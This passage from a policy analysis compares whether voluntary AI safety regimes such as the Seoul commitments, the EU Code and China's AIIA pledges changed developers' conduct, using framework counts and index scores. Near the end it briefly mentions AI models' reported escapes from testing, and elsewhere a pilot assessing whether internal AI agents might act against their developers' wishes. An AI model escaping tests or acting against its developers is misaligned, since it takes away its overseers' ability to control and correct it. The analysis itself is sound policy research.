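Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Cohere. The problem may be less serious than these scores suggest, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public and only one of the eight commitments required signatories to publish anything. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to guard.

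The five companies that scored above zero on weights were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All five accepted the whole EU Code the following summer, and Meta refused it. So on this measure the large signatories of the Code already differed from its best-known holdout at least six months before the Code existed, and the Code can't have caused the difference. (Cohere and IBM also signed the Code, so a zero didn't rule it out.)

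The study includes no holdouts, so it can't show that joining the White House commitments caused any of the conduct it found. King and Lenox also had emissions data on non-members, but nothing comparable existed for AI developers in 2024. Forum members' lead doesn't show that joining improved their conduct either, because the Forum picks companies that already have a safety record.

A company could also score for something it did before signing. Wang and colleagues searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, but the first seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple the following year. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they changed because of the commitment. That would help a good deal, although the companies would still be assessing themselves.

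### Safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which companies have published frontier AI safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names the eight signatories that have not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in November 2025, found the same eight missing.

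| State of the promise, December 2025 | Seoul signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something else (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

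Ten months after the deadline, 60 per cent of the signatories had kept the promise, or 70 per cent on a generous reading of IBM's and Samsung's documents. The total seems to have changed little since, if at all. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and found that Mistral and Zhipu still had no public framework. METR's count is the latest for the other six, and one of the smaller companies could have published since without much notice.

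The evidence partly supports the defenders' view. As they hoped, outsiders could see exactly who had failed and name them, but naming Mistral and Zhipu doesn't seem to have made either company write anything.

Still, all twelve companies that METR credits with a framework had signed at Seoul. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and have no framework. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs before the summit, so signing can't explain those two. Naver and G42 seem less likely to have written one without having promised to, and their frameworks are probably the best evidence that a voluntary safety regime changed what some companies did.

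Publishing a safety framework isn't conclusive evidence that signing changed a developer's behavior, because a developer can write one without promising to. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is not on the Seoul list, published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. It includes "red lines" that can stop a model's release, which the AIIA commitments lacked. New frameworks from large American developers are also little evidence of Seoul's effect, now that Californian law requires them.

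Having a framework is also weakly associated with signing the EU Code. Six of the eight Seoul signatories that accepted the whole Code have a framework, compared with five of the eleven that accepted none of it. If two more of those eleven had frameworks, most of the gap would disappear.

The frameworks also vary a lot in quality, and most are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve against a common list of criteria. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score 54 per cent. The commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. This vagueness weakens the defenders' argument more than the missing documents do, because a vague promise is a poor standard to hold anyone to.

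### Weaker promises to stop

Seoul signatories also promised to stop if they couldn't reduce a model's risks enough. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework the commitment to pause development when its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that a company that stops alone just lets its competitors get ahead.

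Anthropic wasn't the only developer to loosen its safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

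Three of these four companies signed the whole Code and the fourth refused it, so signing made no visible difference here. All four signed the Seoul commitments, but whether any has broken them is debatable, because the text lets each company change its approach if it publicly explains why. On a strict reading, the promise not to go ahead still binds them, whatever their own frameworks now contain.

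The retreat does show that the standard works in the limited way its defenders claim, since people noticed the change because they had an earlier text to compare with. METR's policy director publicly objected and warned that without clear thresholds, risk could rise in small steps that nobody stops. But by June 2026, Anthropic had revised its framework again without restoring the pause.

### What the AIIA signatories disclosed

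The Chinese regime had more follow-up than the Seoul one. After CAICT asked the AIIA signatories for details of their safety work, eighteen companies made some of it public in July 2025. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how industry manages AI safety, counts 43 disclosed practices. They cover all six commitments and include how companies organise their safety teams, where they set their safety baselines, how they run red-team tests and what they do in an emergency.

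CAICT also gives the number of signatories as 22, five more than at the launch. Eighteen of 22 is a higher rate than Seoul's twelve of twenty, but Seoul signatories had to write down the point at which they would stop, while AIIA signatories had to describe something they were already doing. The eighteen companies described 43 practices, an average of about 2.4 each, for six commitments.

Nobody outside the companies seems to have checked their descriptions. CAICT itself recommends test sandboxes and work with third parties, partly to verify companies' disclosures. Test results are scarcer than descriptions. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but it hasn't released the findings.

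Observers disagree about whether the Chinese companies signed a second round of commitments in summer 2025. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, CAICT and other institutions released a China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, which repeats the six original commitments with small changes and adds a seventh on international cooperation. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) described this as a second round and found DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from it. Zhang and colleagues treat it as an update of the first text and report that five new companies signed the update.

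CAICT's account differs from both versions. CAICT says all 22 signatures are on the December 2024 commitments. It describes the July text as a separate document that it took the lead in releasing, and doesn't mention companies signing it. CAICT keeps the list, so its account is the most likely to be right. The five newcomers did sign, but they seem to have joined the original commitments.

If so, DeepSeek had nothing new to sign and its absence was not a retreat. It was reportedly one of the eighteen companies that disclosed their practices that month.

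Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the most telling cases because they signed both texts. None of them has published the framework it promised at Seoul. An official Chinese body pressed signatories of the AIIA text to meet a deadline, but no one was there to do the same for the Seoul text after the Paris summit. That difference probably matters more than the wording of either text.

### Meta without the Code and xAI with one chapter

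Meta publishes much of what a signatory of the Code would. It published version 1.1 of its framework on 14 July 2025, four days before Joel Kaplan announced that the company would not sign. It published a longer second version on 7 April 2026, the month it released the first of its Muse models.

The second version of Meta's framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. For each risk, it describes the outcomes Meta wants to prevent and sorts models into three levels. A "high" model could contribute substantially to one of those outcomes if Meta released it. A "critical" model could do so if Meta merely continued developing it, or could make possible an outcome that nothing else would. Meta holds workshops with outside experts to find dangers it has missed.

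Meta's framework leaves out one of the four kinds of risk that the Code singles out, the harmful manipulation of people. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised Meta's analysis of threats but complained that Meta doesn't disclose its thresholds, gives its board no power over releases and treats chemical and biological risks inadequately.

Meta also accepted outside scrutiny that no regime required. In February and March 2026, it joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). xAI didn't take part, and it isn't clear whether METR asked it to.

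xAI published its current framework on 20 August 2025, three weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter. The timing fits the idea that signing had an effect. But xAI also had two other reasons to publish just then. It had missed the Seoul deadline with only a draft to show, and the AI Act's duties had begun on 2 August.

xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control. It defines a catastrophe more exactly than most, as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. For biological and chemical weapons, it identifies five steps at which xAI's models must not give detailed help, but it doesn't analyse other threats this way. The reviewers judged the thresholds "effectively non-binding" because they found no named person or body with authority to decide, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision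 about release.

| | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Refused | Safety and Security chapter |
| Date of current framework (June 2026) | April 2026 | August 2025 |
| Instructions that steer its chatbot | Not published | Published |
| Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, 2026 | Answered | Not answered |
| METR's pilot assessment | Took part | Not a participant |
| Grade for safety framework | C- | D |
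| Grade for risk assessment | D+ | D- |
| Overall score (out of 4.3) | 1.32 | 0.65 |

The only row in xAI's favour is the one on system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot. xAI publishes its prompts, while Meta, OpenAI and Google keep theirs private. This can't be credited to the Code either, since xAI began publishing them in May 2025 after someone changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and the chatbot made racially charged statements.

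On this evidence, Meta behaves more like a signatory of the safety chapter than xAI does, but the evidence has two limits. The AI Office sees unredacted documents under the Code, so xAI may have given officials something better than the public has seen. And xAI's fall in the index partly reflects a change in what the institute measures. The 2026 edition added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to the current harms area, where xAI got an F after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors.

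### Scores across the three regimes

The index allows a comparison of members and non-members of each regime, but only for nine companies. The table gives each group's average overall score. It excludes xAI from the Code row because xAI signed only one chapter.

| Regime | Members' average | Non-members' average |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 2.1 (4 companies) | 0.6 (5) |
| Seoul commitments | 1.4 (7) | 0.7 (2) |
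| EU Code | 1.8 (4) | 0.9 (4) |

Members score at least about twice as high as non-members in every row. Some of this gap is circular, because the reviewers gave credit for signing. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company accepted the Seoul commitments and whether it signed the Code. Companies with no framework also gained a little in that area for having signed something.

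The circularity doesn't explain the whole gap, though. For risk assessment, the institute told reviewers to look at the tests companies had run and ignore their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and the other four, including Mistral, an F.

The difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which hold the top three places and have joined every regime open to them among the three. Without them, the pattern for the Code reverses. The two remaining companies that signed any of it, Mistral and xAI, scored 0.3 and 0.7, while Meta, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which signed none, averaged 0.9. The three leaders were also working together in the Forum before the other regimes existed. The most likely explanation is that companies already doing more were more willing to sign, and that signing by itself did little for Mistral or xAI.

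Legal requirements may explain some of the holdouts' ratings. The reviewers thought that Zhipu's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation, which requires security assessments before a public release, rather than the companies' own initiative.

All these scores measure what companies publish or agree to tell an assessor, and the institute acknowledges it can't always distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Companies with high scores can also have safety failures. The two at the top, Anthropic and OpenAI, are the ones the European Commission may investigate over their models' escapes from testing.

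The AI Office is in the best position to compare signatories with holdouts, because it receives the signatories' files and can demand equivalent ones from Meta. It doesn't appear to have published an assessment of either group. Even a short anonymised summary of how the two sets of files differ would be better evidence than any of the public scores.
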